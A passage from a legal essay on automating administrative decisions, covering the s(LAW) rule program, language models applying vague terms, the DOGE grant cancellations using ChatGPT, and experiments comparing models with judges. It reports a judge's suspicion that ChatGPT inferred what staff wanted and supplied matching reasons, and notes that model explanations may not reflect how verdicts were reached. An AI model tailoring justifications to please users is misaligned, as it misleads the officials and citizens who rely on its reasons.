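no force majeure    if  not "force majeure"
```

The programmers deliberately made the last two lines refer to each other. The program searches for sets of statements that fit all the rules at once, and here it finds two, one with force majeure and one without. s(LAW) keeps both and works out the consequences of each, whereas a conventional logic program would settle on one.

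Arias and colleagues ran the program on six invented pupils, all from non-bilingual schools and all applying for the bilingual section:

| Pupil | What the file shows | Can she get a place? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large family, sibling at the school, English certificate | yes | nothing |
| 2 | the same, but no English certificate | no | nothing |
| 3 | large family, English certificate, no sibling at the school, lives in another district | yes, if there is force majeure | a vague term |
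| 4 | sibling at the school, but no clear evidence of benefits or of an English certificate | yes, if she has both | missing facts |
| 5 | meets no requirement, but is a foreign pupil | yes, if the school uses its power to favour foreign pupils | a discretionary choice |
| 6 | meets no requirement, but belongs to an ethnic group the school wants to favour | no, because that criterion is unlawful | nothing |

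The program prints its reasons in ordinary language with each answer. For pupil 3, the reasons include "it is assumed that 'force_majeure' holds". If the user asks whether the pupil could get a place without force majeure, the program finds no way. An official who reads this knows that the case depends only on whether force majeure applies.

For pupil 5, the same pair of circular lines of code produces two outcomes, one in which the school applies its own criterion and one in which it doesn't. The programmers added checks that the criterion serves the purpose of the rules and doesn't discriminate by sex, race or religion. These checks stop the school from favouring pupil 6.

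The checks also show where the programmers made judgements. They classed favouring foreign pupils as a way to promote diversity, and nothing in the code treats it as discrimination. A lawyer for a rejected Spanish pupil might disagree, but the program doesn't flag this as an open question, because it flags only the questions its programmers left open. The lawyer can still find the line in the code and challenge it.

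According to Arias and colleagues, most Spanish scholars reject full automation where an authority exercises discretion. The program therefore checks what the law fixes and lists the lawful options, and the school chooses among them. This works for allocating school places because storms are rare, so force majeure is not at issue in most files.

s(LAW) would help much less with the case of the roofer who has tax debts. Given the German rule on trade bans, it would report that the authority must close his firm if he is unreliable and the ban is necessary, and may not close it otherwise, which the official already knew. Every contested trade ban depends on whether those conditions are met, so a program that leaves that question to the official saves hardly any work.

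### The roofer's file in a language model

If a trade office used a language model, the prompt (the text the model receives) would include the statute, the courts' definition of an unreliable trader, the roofer's file and his letter about the instalment plan. The office would add its own instructions, for example to treat unpaid social insurance contributions as a serious sign of unreliability, and to state the result first and then give reasons in 150 words.

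The model breaks all this text into short pieces, converts them into numbers and uses these to calculate how likely each possible next piece is. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. By the time the word "unreliable" appears, the 38,000 euros of tax debt, the four-year-old conviction, the office's instructions and the style of the roofer's letter have all gone into the same calculation. Unlike a rule program, which tests whether a fee has arrived, the software has no separate step that tests whether the condition "unreliable" is met.

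If the model gives "unreliable" a probability of 55 per cent and "reliable" 45 per cent, it may print "unreliable". The reasons that follow will support that word, perhaps as firmly as they would have at 99 per cent. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This often improves the answer, but it spreads the judgement over hundreds of words, and a phrase among them such as "the debt has grown steadily" may already have made "unreliable" the more likely answer.

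*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a paper on AI in benefits decisions, describes language models as producing fluent, assured answers whether or not the evidence supports them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a word has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one. Its example is an American insurance dispute about whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model the question as an experiment. The model answered yes and gave a tidy explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Neither answer set out the competing definitions at issue in the dispute.

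The office could tell the model to point out close calls, and a good model would often do so sensibly. But the model generates that warning by the same process as the rest of its answer, and may leave it out when it is needed. s(LAW) always includes a line about the assumption when the result depends on a term the programmers left open.

Unjustified confidence was a problem before language models, though. Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, according to *Learning When Not to Decide*. A rule program that treats two hygiene fines as proof of unreliability doesn't flag this as a judgement either, but an auditor can at least find it in the code.

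### What becomes of the legal line

The German federal limit leaves a gap for vague legal terms. This gap did little harm with rule programs, because an authority that wanted to automate trade bans would first have had to write a formula for reliability, and no formula would have worked well. With a language model, the authority can paste the statute into a prompt and have a plausible draft decision within a minute. The technical difficulty therefore no longer protects the roofer, though the authority would still need a legal provision before it could send the decision out unread.

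In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The administration wanted to stop funding projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of the staff used ChatGPT to apply this vague term, according to *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* by McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the case. The staff member was looking for further grants to cancel among those that the agency's own employees had found unconnected with DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters.

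He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it. The model answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps. Its stated reason for the second answer was that the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

The judge ruled that the terminations violated the constitution and that the DOGE staff had no authority to make them, but she didn't rule that an agency may never use a language model for such a task. The staff were looking for grants to cancel, and a careful official with a better prompt would surely have got better answers, so the case is weak evidence about what models can do, though better evidence about how prompts affect their answers.

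#### The prompt as a guideline

The question about DEI worked as an administrative guideline because it fixed how to read a vague term in every case. The words "at all" set the threshold very low. If the prompt had asked whether DEI was the project's main purpose, many answers would probably have changed. Yet nobody published the question, and even the agency's acting chairman, whose name appeared on the termination letters, didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned it. The prompt became known only after the judge ordered the government to hand over more documents, about 3,700 in all.

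The government argued that any objectionable classification was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, calling the model "the Government's chosen instrument" (quoted in SDNY Blog). On that view, an authority that puts a vague term into a prompt is responsible for how the model interprets it, even if none of its staff chose or would have agreed with that interpretation.

People and language models deal differently with gaps in their instructions. Officials who receive an odd instruction can ask what it means or object to it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change on online platforms, where language models now apply the rules on harmful content. Previously, the people who labelled content would test a draft rule on invented cases and report what was unclear. Now the company puts the rule into a prompt and has to compare the results with human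 judgements to find out whether the model interprets the rule as intended.

#### One change for every case

Palla and colleagues count it as an advantage that a company can change its policy by rewriting the prompt. An authority would benefit too. If a court held that the trade office gave old convictions too much weight, the office could correct the instruction the same day for all later cases.

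But the office can also change its practice without meaning to. Palla and colleagues cite studies in which using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing capitalization and spacing, affected how well models performed. A clerk who tidies the prompt's layout might make the office stricter with every trader in town, and lawyers would probably not think to check the layout. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports a test by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who reworded each of five legal questions 2,000 times and found that the models' answers depended considerably on the wording.

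Replacing the model can have a similar effect. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether AI responses complied with each of 56 rules. Most of the models tended to read the rules broadly, but how broadly depended on the model and the rule. A new official may also be stricter than the last one, but that affects only the files the official handles, while a new model is applied to every file.

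#### Reasons written after the answer

The staff member's prompt asked ChatGPT for a yes or no first and an explanation afterwards, so the explanation had to fit an answer already given. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the staff were looking for and supplied reasons to match. Nobody tested this, but many of the explanations were poor enough to make the suspicion reasonable.

The reasons s(LAW) prints are the steps it followed to reach its result, though those steps can be wrong in law. A language model's stated reasons are not guaranteed to reflect the calculation that produced its verdict. This matters less when the reasons are visibly bad, because a wrong result is then easier to notice than when the reasons are well written. The agency's acting chairman read some of the explanations, saw that they identified no link to DEI, and asked for those grants to continue, but the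 DOGE staff refused.

### One right answer, or discretion in all but name

Under German doctrine, a vague term has one right answer, which the courts determine. This provides one defence of letting a machine interpret such terms. If the model is wrong about the roofer, judges replace its answer with their own, just as they would replace an official's. Arias and colleagues describe a similar position in Spain, where judges check whether an authority applied "force majeure" correctly but may not ask why it preferred one lawful option to another. On this view, § 35a is right to treat vague terms differently from discretion, and a model should be judged only by how often it is right.

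On the opposing view, making the forecast in the roofer's case comes very close to exercising discretion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in many legal contexts either answer is logically defensible, so the law entrusts the question to a person whose judgement people have reason to trust. Two careful officials could read the roofer's file and make opposite forecasts without either misunderstanding the statute, so whoever makes the forecast is choosing between defensible results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object similarly to the landscaping experiment. Even a perfectly dependable model would not have solved the problem, because the question was based on the assumption that the word had a single correct meaning. A judge would have compared the possible meanings and defended one of them in public, where later courts could criticise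 it.

The code of s(LAW) gives this view some support. It represents the vague term, force majeure, and the school's discretion with the same pair of circular lines, because in both cases the rules and the facts leave two outcomes possible. Only the discretionary choice has extra checks for purpose and discrimination. The legal difference comes later, when a judge decides afresh whether there was force majeure but lets the school's choice stand.

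The first view is correct that a court has the final say if the roofer sues. But most people don't sue, and for them the authority's reading is final, whether it came from an official or a model. The doctrine of the one right answer was a way to divide work between authorities and courts. It doesn't imply that an authority can find that answer without judgement, and a limit on automation has to address how the authority finds it.

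The second view goes too far if it covers plain cases, as the French Senate's proposal did. No competent official would doubt that an ordinary salary is "regular income", but officials would disagree about the roofer, even though both decisions are bound.

### Possible repairs

#### Publishing the prompt

Judge Newsom disclosed his questions and the models' answers, and recommended that other judges do so too. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) recounts his point that judges who rely on dictionaries rarely explain why they picked one definition over another. An authority could publish its prompts as it publishes guidelines. If the question about DEI had been public from the start, the plaintiffs wouldn't have needed a court order to learn how the staff had chosen the grants. The roofer would learn from a published prompt that his unpaid contributions count heavily, and could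 explain them.

The authority would have to publish the exact text, including its layout, because layout can affect the result. Even then, readers would see what the office told the model but not how the model applies it. An instruction to treat unpaid contributions as "serious" doesn't reveal whether an instalment plan outweighs them. Traders with good advisers could also word their letters to suit the prompt, but this is a smaller problem because they can already word them to suit the statute.

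*Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) describes a system that collects court decisions on a vague concept and has a model summarise them into an explanation of the term, with examples of what does and doesn't fall under it and criteria for unusual cases. Lawyers at the authority could correct such a text, publish it and put it into the prompt as a fuller guideline, so that people would do part of the interpreting publicly. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a definition can settle which meaning of a word applies and still leave its boundary unclear. The courts have already defined unreliability, and the roofer is still a hard case under their definition.

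#### Fixing the version

If the authority kept the model, the prompt and the settings fixed, an expert could rerun the brass band's application, and the policy would not change by accident. Unless the authority runs its own copy of the model, this depends on the supplier, who may withdraw an old model.

A fixed version also keeps its mistakes, so if the model misjudges traders whose German is poor, it will still misjudge them next year. Corbo warns that when many legal bodies rely on one model, it can make the same error everywhere, even if it is more accurate than each body's previous method. At present, a trader who thinks one town's office is too harsh can at least point to the practice in the next town.

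#### Handing over the cases on which the runs disagree

The trade office could run each file through the language model several times and pass it to an official whenever the results differ. Differing results would show where judgement begins, which a single result doesn't show. If the model rated the roofer unreliable in seven runs and reliable in three, an official would decide his case, preferably without seeing that count.

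The office would need more runs than it might expect to detect an unclear case. Suppose the model classifies a trader as unreliable nine times out of ten. If the runs are independent, the chance that five of them all give that result, so that the case passes as clear, is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With ten runs the chance is still 35 per cent. The office would need 29 runs to bring it below 5 per cent, although a computer can do that easily.

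The test also conflicts with the previous repair. If the office made decisions repeatable by setting the software always to select the most likely next piece of text, repeated runs would nearly always agree, and the test would find almost nothing. The office could vary the wording of its instructions instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system for content rules that applies several paraphrases of the same rule to a case. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the rules, who may also find that the rule itself is unclear.

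Agreement between runs, however, doesn't show that a case is easy. A model that always overlooks the instalment plan will give the same wrong answer 29 times. Using models from different companies would help only partly, because they learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistake. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider agreement potentially more troubling than disagreement, because it can make a contested reading look like the only one.

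#### Combining the two techniques

A language model could extract the facts from the file, with a quotation for each, and a program like s(LAW) could apply the rules to them and leave the vague terms open. The official would then see a list of what the law settles and what it doesn't. This would work well for pupil 3 in Madrid, since the model would only have to find her address, her family's size and her English certificate.

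The roofer's case requires judgement earlier, because the model has to decide whether one payment shows that he "is keeping to" the instalment plan and whether a sentence in his letter is an explanation or an excuse. If the model enters "keeps to the plan: yes" as a fact, the program will treat it like a date of birth and not mark it as open. Whatever the model enters, the program still has to leave the official to decide whether he is reliable.

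## Experiments on language models applying rules and standards

An authority that lets an official decide what counts as "reliable" assumes that officials apply the word better than a language model would. Researchers have started to test such assumptions, mostly on invented cases and with judges instead of officials. Where lawyers agree on the right answer, recent models have followed the law more faithfully than judges have. Results are more mixed for vague words, and a model's answer in a borderline case can depend on how the question is phrased.

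### A war crimes appeal

The best-known experiment was first run without AI. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and the lower court's decision was either consistent with an earlier ruling or in conflict with it. This precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent, though fairly weak, would influence the judges more than the defendant's character.

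Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Its decisions, like those of law students in the same experiment, depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy. They tried and failed to make the model decide more like the judges by changing the prompt. They call it a formalist, meaning that it applies the law and ignores everything else, whereas a realist would also weigh fairness or sympathy. In the published version, Posner and Saran (2026) describe GPT-4o as a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. They later found the same pattern in several other leading models.

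Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version of the case, so the figure of 45 per cent is rough. Running GPT-4o many times measures its behaviour more precisely, but it is a bit like asking one judge the same question repeatedly.

In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and questions of policy but did not mention the defendant's character. So people's written reasons, like a model's, can leave out what influenced them.

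### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, compared a precise rule with an open standard, which the war crimes appeal did not do. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The judges had to say whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The accident had happened in one of these states, and both people involved lived in the other.

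In the experiment Klerman and Spamann describe, some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming and others in South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard under which judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, weighing several connections, including where the accident happened and where the parties live. The experiment also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

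Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Sympathy had no effect this time. In a later summary, they add that judges who should have applied the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the old rule would have required.

Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they report that the model reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges did so in 52 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance with two possible answers. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, also made no mistakes.

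| | War crimes appeal | Car accident |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 31 | 61 |
| What the researchers varied | precedent; sympathy for the defendant | rule or standard; state of the accident; sympathy for one side |
| What the judges did | sympathy mattered, precedent had no detectable effect | 52 per cent followed the law; no effect of sympathy |
| What the model did | GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy | GPT-5 followed the law in 100 per cent of cases |

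The gap between 52 and 100 per cent probably exaggerates how much better the model is. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it allows. Federal judges also have clerks who research technical questions like this one, but in the experiment they worked without them.

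The standard was also less open than it sounds. Courts have applied the "most significant relationship" test for decades, and lawyers can work out which answer it gives when two people from the same state crash in another. No similar case law settles whether the indebted roofer will keep to his instalment plan. GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that a model can apply loosely worded law once courts have largely settled its meaning. That is still more than many lawyers expected of machines when Germany adopted its federal limit in 2016.

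### Is it good to follow the law so closely?

Posner himself expressed doubts in an April 2026 lecture, which University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises. He pointed out that law students are rigid in the same way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions and miss what actually influences judges.

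For a bound decision, a student's rigidity is mostly a virtue. An adult who has paid 60 euros has a right to the stall permit, even if the clerk finds him unpleasant. If the rule is too harsh, parliament can change it, and until then applicants are better off with an authority that doesn't make exceptions for people it likes.

Discretionary decisions differ from rule-bound ones because the authority must consider the individual case. A model that always followed the guideline would breach that duty under both German and French law.

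Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how language models decide cases in which a legal rule conflicts with what would be just. In six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from 2024 and 2025, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rules against justice, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the legal rules when told to decide by what was just.

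Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed the models' answers very little, although both affected people's answers. The models became somewhat less rigid when the prompt told them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

One sentence in the prompt could therefore change an authority's decision. Suppose the village brass band sends its application for instruments a day late because its chairman was in hospital, and the fund's guideline excludes late applications. The statute behind the fund also limits grants to half the price of an instrument, and the band has asked for the whole price. An official could excuse the delay and still enforce the limit. A model that behaved as in these experiments might refuse the application if told to apply the rules, and pay the full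 price if told to be fair.

The experiments don't establish that models can't exercise discretion. Katz and Zamir set law against justice, but in a discretionary decision the law itself requires the authority to consider the circumstances, so a model that follows the law closely might consider them too. GPT-5 did something similar when it weighed the connections to Kansas and Nebraska. An authority could list in the prompt what the model has to weigh and which limits it must respect, then test it on past cases where officials made exceptions. The results so far are a good reason to do this before using a model, and they give little support to Bavaria's decision to allow such use without requiring a test.

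### The same question in other words

Other researchers have tested how consistently a model interprets a word. After Judge Newsom asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, two critics of this use of language models put his question to ChatGPT 100 times. According to their post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, it answered yes 68 times and no 18 times. The other 14 times, it said the installation could be landscaping under certain conditions. At those rates, two people who each asked once would get different kinds of answer almost half the time (1 − 0.68² − 0.18² − 0.14² ≈ 0.49).

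*Prompting from the bench* describes a much larger test, with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one of them, a driver named John has a policy that covers damage to car accessories, and the question is whether that includes a navigation device that was in the car. The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine forms. Some were plain, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", and others asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John is *not* covered. The model gave the same answer to all nine forms in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

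Some of the models were hardly reading the disputes at all. Asked the plain question, three of them gave one answer to all 138.

These results are weak evidence about the models an authority would buy today. The researchers chose mostly small models, and deliberately ones that had received little further training after learning from large amounts of text. The strongest, GPT-4, was first released in March 2023 and gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 disputes. Double negatives also confuse people, and a trade office would have no good reason to ask a model whether it disagrees that the roofer is not reliable. But when the researchers left out the four forms that caused the most trouble, the models were still unanimous in only a third of cases, even though some of the remaining forms merely swapped the order of "yes" and "no".

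A person who wants a particular result can exploit this by trying different wordings until the model gives it, which the researchers call prompt shopping. They cite an earlier study by Waldon and colleagues, which used two disputes to show how easily small edits could change a model's judgement. An official who has already decided to refuse an application could reword the prompt until the model's answer was also to refuse, then put that answer in the file.

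The models could also be compared with people, because 1,338 Americans had already answered questions about the 138 disputes. When asked the plain question, GPT-4 leaned towards "covered" in roughly the same disputes where more people did. Its leaning accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers, more than any other model's.

Newer models seem to agree with one another more. *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026) reports that people disagree with one another much more than models do, even when the models come from different companies or have different settings and prompts. It also uses data from Choi, who asked people and models about the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, missed the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points. A typical individual missed it by 21 to 23 points,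 so a model's answer was about as good a guide to what people in general think as one person's.

That is a real improvement, but the public is a poor source for what a statute means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". Public opinion is also the wrong measure for many official decisions. German courts have given "unreliable" a legal definition, so the roofer's case doesn't depend on how many people would call him that.

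### Tests on administrative tasks

#### Choosing immigrants

Few experiments involve the work of public authorities. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had two OpenAI models choose between the two invented immigrants in each of 10,000 random pairs. The models were a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and an April 2024 version of GPT-4. Each profile listed nine attributes, including education, job, country of origin and earlier trips to the United States. The researchers prompted the models to imagine working for the immigration office and to name the better case. The prompt contained no statute or guideline, so the models had complete discretion.

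Mao and Zhao compared the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of people in an earlier survey of the same design. The applicant's plans for work had the largest effect on the choices of the people and both models. The choices differed more for applicants who had once entered the country without permission. People were 28.7 per cent less likely to choose such an applicant and GPT-3.5 was 34.7 per cent less likely, while GPT-4 rejected them almost every time.

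In one pair, a gardener from China competed with a child carer from the Philippines. The gardener spoke through an interpreter and had once visited on a tourist visa, while the carer spoke fluent English but had once entered illegally. GPT-3.5 chose the carer and GPT-4 chose the gardener. An immigration office that replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 would have adopted a near-total ban on people who had once entered illegally, without anyone having to decide on it.

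Mao and Zhao see potential in such models because their choices resemble people's. This is a strange reason, since the same paper begins with evidence that immigration officers' decisions are biased. Mao and Zhao also found that the models held stereotypes about nationalities and favoured privileged groups. Both models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may choose quite differently. The test would still have a problem, because if the law gives no criteria, the model supplies its own, and agreement with a survey doesn't make those criteria lawful.

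#### Disability benefits

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared how language models, physicians and psychologists assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders, including whether to grant them disability benefits. Changing the order of the information or the type of photograph in the file did not significantly affect the experts or the models. The experts granted benefits slightly more often than the models.

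However, both groups were inconsistent in how their ratings of a person's abilities related to their decisions on whether that person needed long-term help. An authority could check for this fault without knowing the right decision. If two applicants get the same rating and only one gets the benefit, somebody ought to explain the difference.

The models also averaged much higher than the experts on a measure of intellectual humility, at 41 against 29. The models' scores were nearly all alike, while the experts' varied widely. A model that expresses the same degree of humility about every file does not help the authority find the doubtful ones.

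#### Complaints about financial companies

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (November 2026) comes closest to testing AI on the mail an authority receives every day. It used real complaints from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that collects complaints about banks and lenders. Two language models, instructed to keep the facts the same, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles to sound like people of different ages, regions, levels of education and social positions. AI systems then decided what remedy the person should get.

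Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of comparisons. The differences remained when the researchers used only rewrites that had passed a separate check of the facts.

Rewriting every complaint in a standard style before the system read it did not make individual decisions more stable, and for one system it reversed two of the gaps between social groups. Deciding each complaint in three styles and averaging the scores reduced disagreement about money by less than one percentage point.

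The brass band has reason to worry about this. If its chairman writes clumsy German, the fund could correct his grammar before the model reads the application, but the band might still lose because of how the corrected version happens to be worded.

### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose that, for any given file, a model gives the same answer in 95 of 100 runs, and that the runs are independent. If an authority uses the model once for each of 10,000 applicants, about 500 of them will get the rarer answer.

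If the authority ran all the files again, 95 per cent of those 500 people, or 475, would get the usual answer instead. But 5 per cent of the other 9,500 applicants, which is also 475, would now get the rarer one. So 950 people have an answer that another run would have changed:

10,000 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 950

The authority could run each file three times and use the majority answer. It would then use the rarer answer in only 0.725 per cent of files, and repeating the whole procedure would change about 144 results.

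Real files are unlikely to be so uniform, though. Most applications are clear, and the doubtful ones cause most of the variation. If the model always gives the same answer for 9,000 files and is split evenly on the other 1,000, it still gives the most common answer in 95 of 100 runs on average.

| Results that would change if the authority repeated the procedure | Every file at 95 to 5 | 9,000 clear files, 1,000 at 50 to 50 |
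|---|---|---|
| One run per file | 950 | 500 |
| Majority of three runs per file | about 144 | 500 |

Voting doesn't make the results for the 1,000 evenly split files any less random, because a majority of three coin tosses is as random as one toss. The authority would do better to find these files through repeated runs and give them to officials. It can't tell from an average consistency of 95 per cent which of the two situations it is in, so it should ask the supplier for results for each file.

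Setting the software to give the same answer every time it reads the same file would only hide the problem. If its answers were close to evenly split before, a slightly different letter from the applicant could still have changed the decision. At the rates in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, between 260 and 630 of 10,000 people would get a different decision about money if they had described the same facts in another style.

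### How much people disagree

Before rejecting a model for such numbers, an authority should know how often its own staff disagree. In most of the available comparisons, models were more consistent than people. Katz and Zamir found far less variation among models than among people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and three families of models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) set in two fictional criminal cases, one of rape and one of violence. The judges' sentences varied significantly more than the models'.

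The models' sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study takes this as a sign that models may be more accurate, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. The inference is weak. If half the judges would give a man four years and the other half eight, a model that always gives six will match the average exactly, even if every judge thinks six is wrong. Sentencing at the average has some value because it protects defendants from an unusually harsh judge, but closeness to the average doesn't show that a sentence fits the crime.

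The war crimes experiment suggests that human decisions can be very inconsistent. Taken at face value, a difference of 45 per cent means that swapping a likeable defendant for an unlikeable one would change the result in at least 45 of 100 appeals. That is far more than the 2.6 to 6.3 per cent by which writing style changed the decisions on complaints. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the appeal was simulated for an experiment, while the complaints were a sample of ordinary ones.

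The car accident experiment is harder to use because the share of judges who followed the law, 52 per cent, doesn't show how often two judges disagreed. Those who used the old rule instead of the standard may have agreed with each other, even though they got the law wrong.

None of these figures comes from officials who handle permits or grants. A clerk who checks whether 60 euros have arrived will surely be right more than 95% of the time, and two officials who read the roofer's file may well disagree more often than two runs of a model. An authority could measure this itself by giving the same 300 old files to two officials who don't consult each other, and to the model twice. It would need to measure routine and contested files separately, because a good average on routine files could hide a bad result on contested ones.

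### When several answers are lawful

Scoring the answers in these experiments requires a right answer to compare them with. The car accident case took it from legal doctrine, the sentencing study from the average judge, and the insurance disputes from a survey of the public. If a fund for musical instruments has money for one band and two deserve it equally, there is no right answer. A model that chooses the first band in all 100 runs is more predictable than one that chooses each band 50 times, but it isn't more correct.

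The quality of a model's reasons may not help the authority judge whether its decision is right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where their predictions could be compared with the real outcomes. Three people graded the models' legal reasoning, and well-argued predictions were about as likely to be wrong as poorly argued ones.

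The three human graders agreed on how comprehensive the reasoning was hardly more often than chance would produce (0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). That alone could hide part of any connection between good reasoning and right results. The researchers also had three recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade the same texts. The models agreed with one another much more than the people did, but their grades corresponded only weakly with the human ones. An authority that used a second model to check the reasons of the first might therefore get very consistent approval that was only weak evidence that the reasons were good.

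Tests can find faults in a model's decisions even when there is no single right answer. An authority can check whether the model stays within the law's limits, and whether the result changes when only the applicant's name or style changes. It can also compare the distribution of models' and people's answers to the same cases, as Katz and Zamir did. A model that fails such tests is unfit for the job. Passing them shows that a choice is permissible but doesn't explain it, so if a fund chooses one band over another, the losing band may still want to know why.

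Posner would leave close calls to people for this reason. In his lecture, he said he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about the result. An official who chose the other band can at least defend the choice to the losing one and to the town council, and may change her mind next year. This argument is strong when the roofer could lose his firm because of the decision. For a grant of 3,000 euros, many bands might accept the machine's choice if it came in a week instead of eight months, but an authority can't determine from test scores whether they should.

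## The same hypothetical cases in eleven legal systems, and other tests proposed

Experiments can show how often a language model errs, but lawmakers still have to choose which decisions to keep for people. German federal law keeps those that involve discretion. In a comparative study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* (2026), experts on eleven legal systems solved the same hypothetical cases, which gives some idea of how much discretion matters elsewhere. They resolved more of the cases on the lack of stated reasons than on discretion.

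### How the study worked

The method comes from the Common Core project, which Mauro Bussani and Ugo Mattei launched in 1993 to compare European private law. Lawyers who describe their own law in general terms may use the same word for different things, so the project instead gives them a set of concrete facts and asks them to explain how their legal system would resolve the case, taking account of statutes, rulings, scholarship and official practice.

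The questionnaire has six general questions and seven cases. Ferrari Zumbini, who led the project, explains that the experts discussed a draft in Rome in April 2024, replaced one case, added another and adjusted all the cases so that each could arise in every system. The systems are Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the UK, the EU itself, China and the United States.

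The general questions in Ferrari Zumbini, Conticelli and Parona's *Questionnaire* cover legal bases, transparency, human involvement and who builds the software, but not discretion, so an expert who relies on discretion in an answer has probably chosen to. The answers for each system are predictions by one or two people. Most date from the end of 2024, before Bavaria and Austria changed their laws.

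### The refused bonus

Mrs Ratatouille owns a restaurant and applies online for a 5,000-euro bonus for businesses that lost money in the pandemic. After she fills in every field, the platform blocks her application and displays a message that she isn't eligible. It gives no reason and doesn't let her try again. The office tells her that the block counts as a formal refusal.

A similar dispute reached the District Court of Amsterdam in 2022. A digital form had stopped a man from completing his application for pandemic support because his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that a message on a screen wasn't a decision he could contest, but the court disagreed.

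In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) answer for Austria and China, and the same chapter contains nine other answers. No expert thinks the algorithm prevents courts from reviewing the refusal. The German and Spanish experts ask whether the bonus involves discretion, because the answer determines whether a machine may decide at all. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, who answer for Germany, assume that the criteria are objective facts and conclude that § 35a allows full automation. They would still fault the refusal for not giving reasons, but the authority could supply them during the lawsuit.

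Leonardo Parona, the expert for the EU, also assumes precise criteria but considers the refusal unlawful because no EU legislation authorises the automated decision. In France the refusal would be void because the platform didn't disclose that an algorithm had made the decision. The refusal is arbitrary according to the British answer. The American experts think Mrs Ratatouille might not get her case heard, since a federal court dismissed a suit by a man who blamed a computer error for the loss of his pandemic payment. The court did not consider the loss a sufficient injury.

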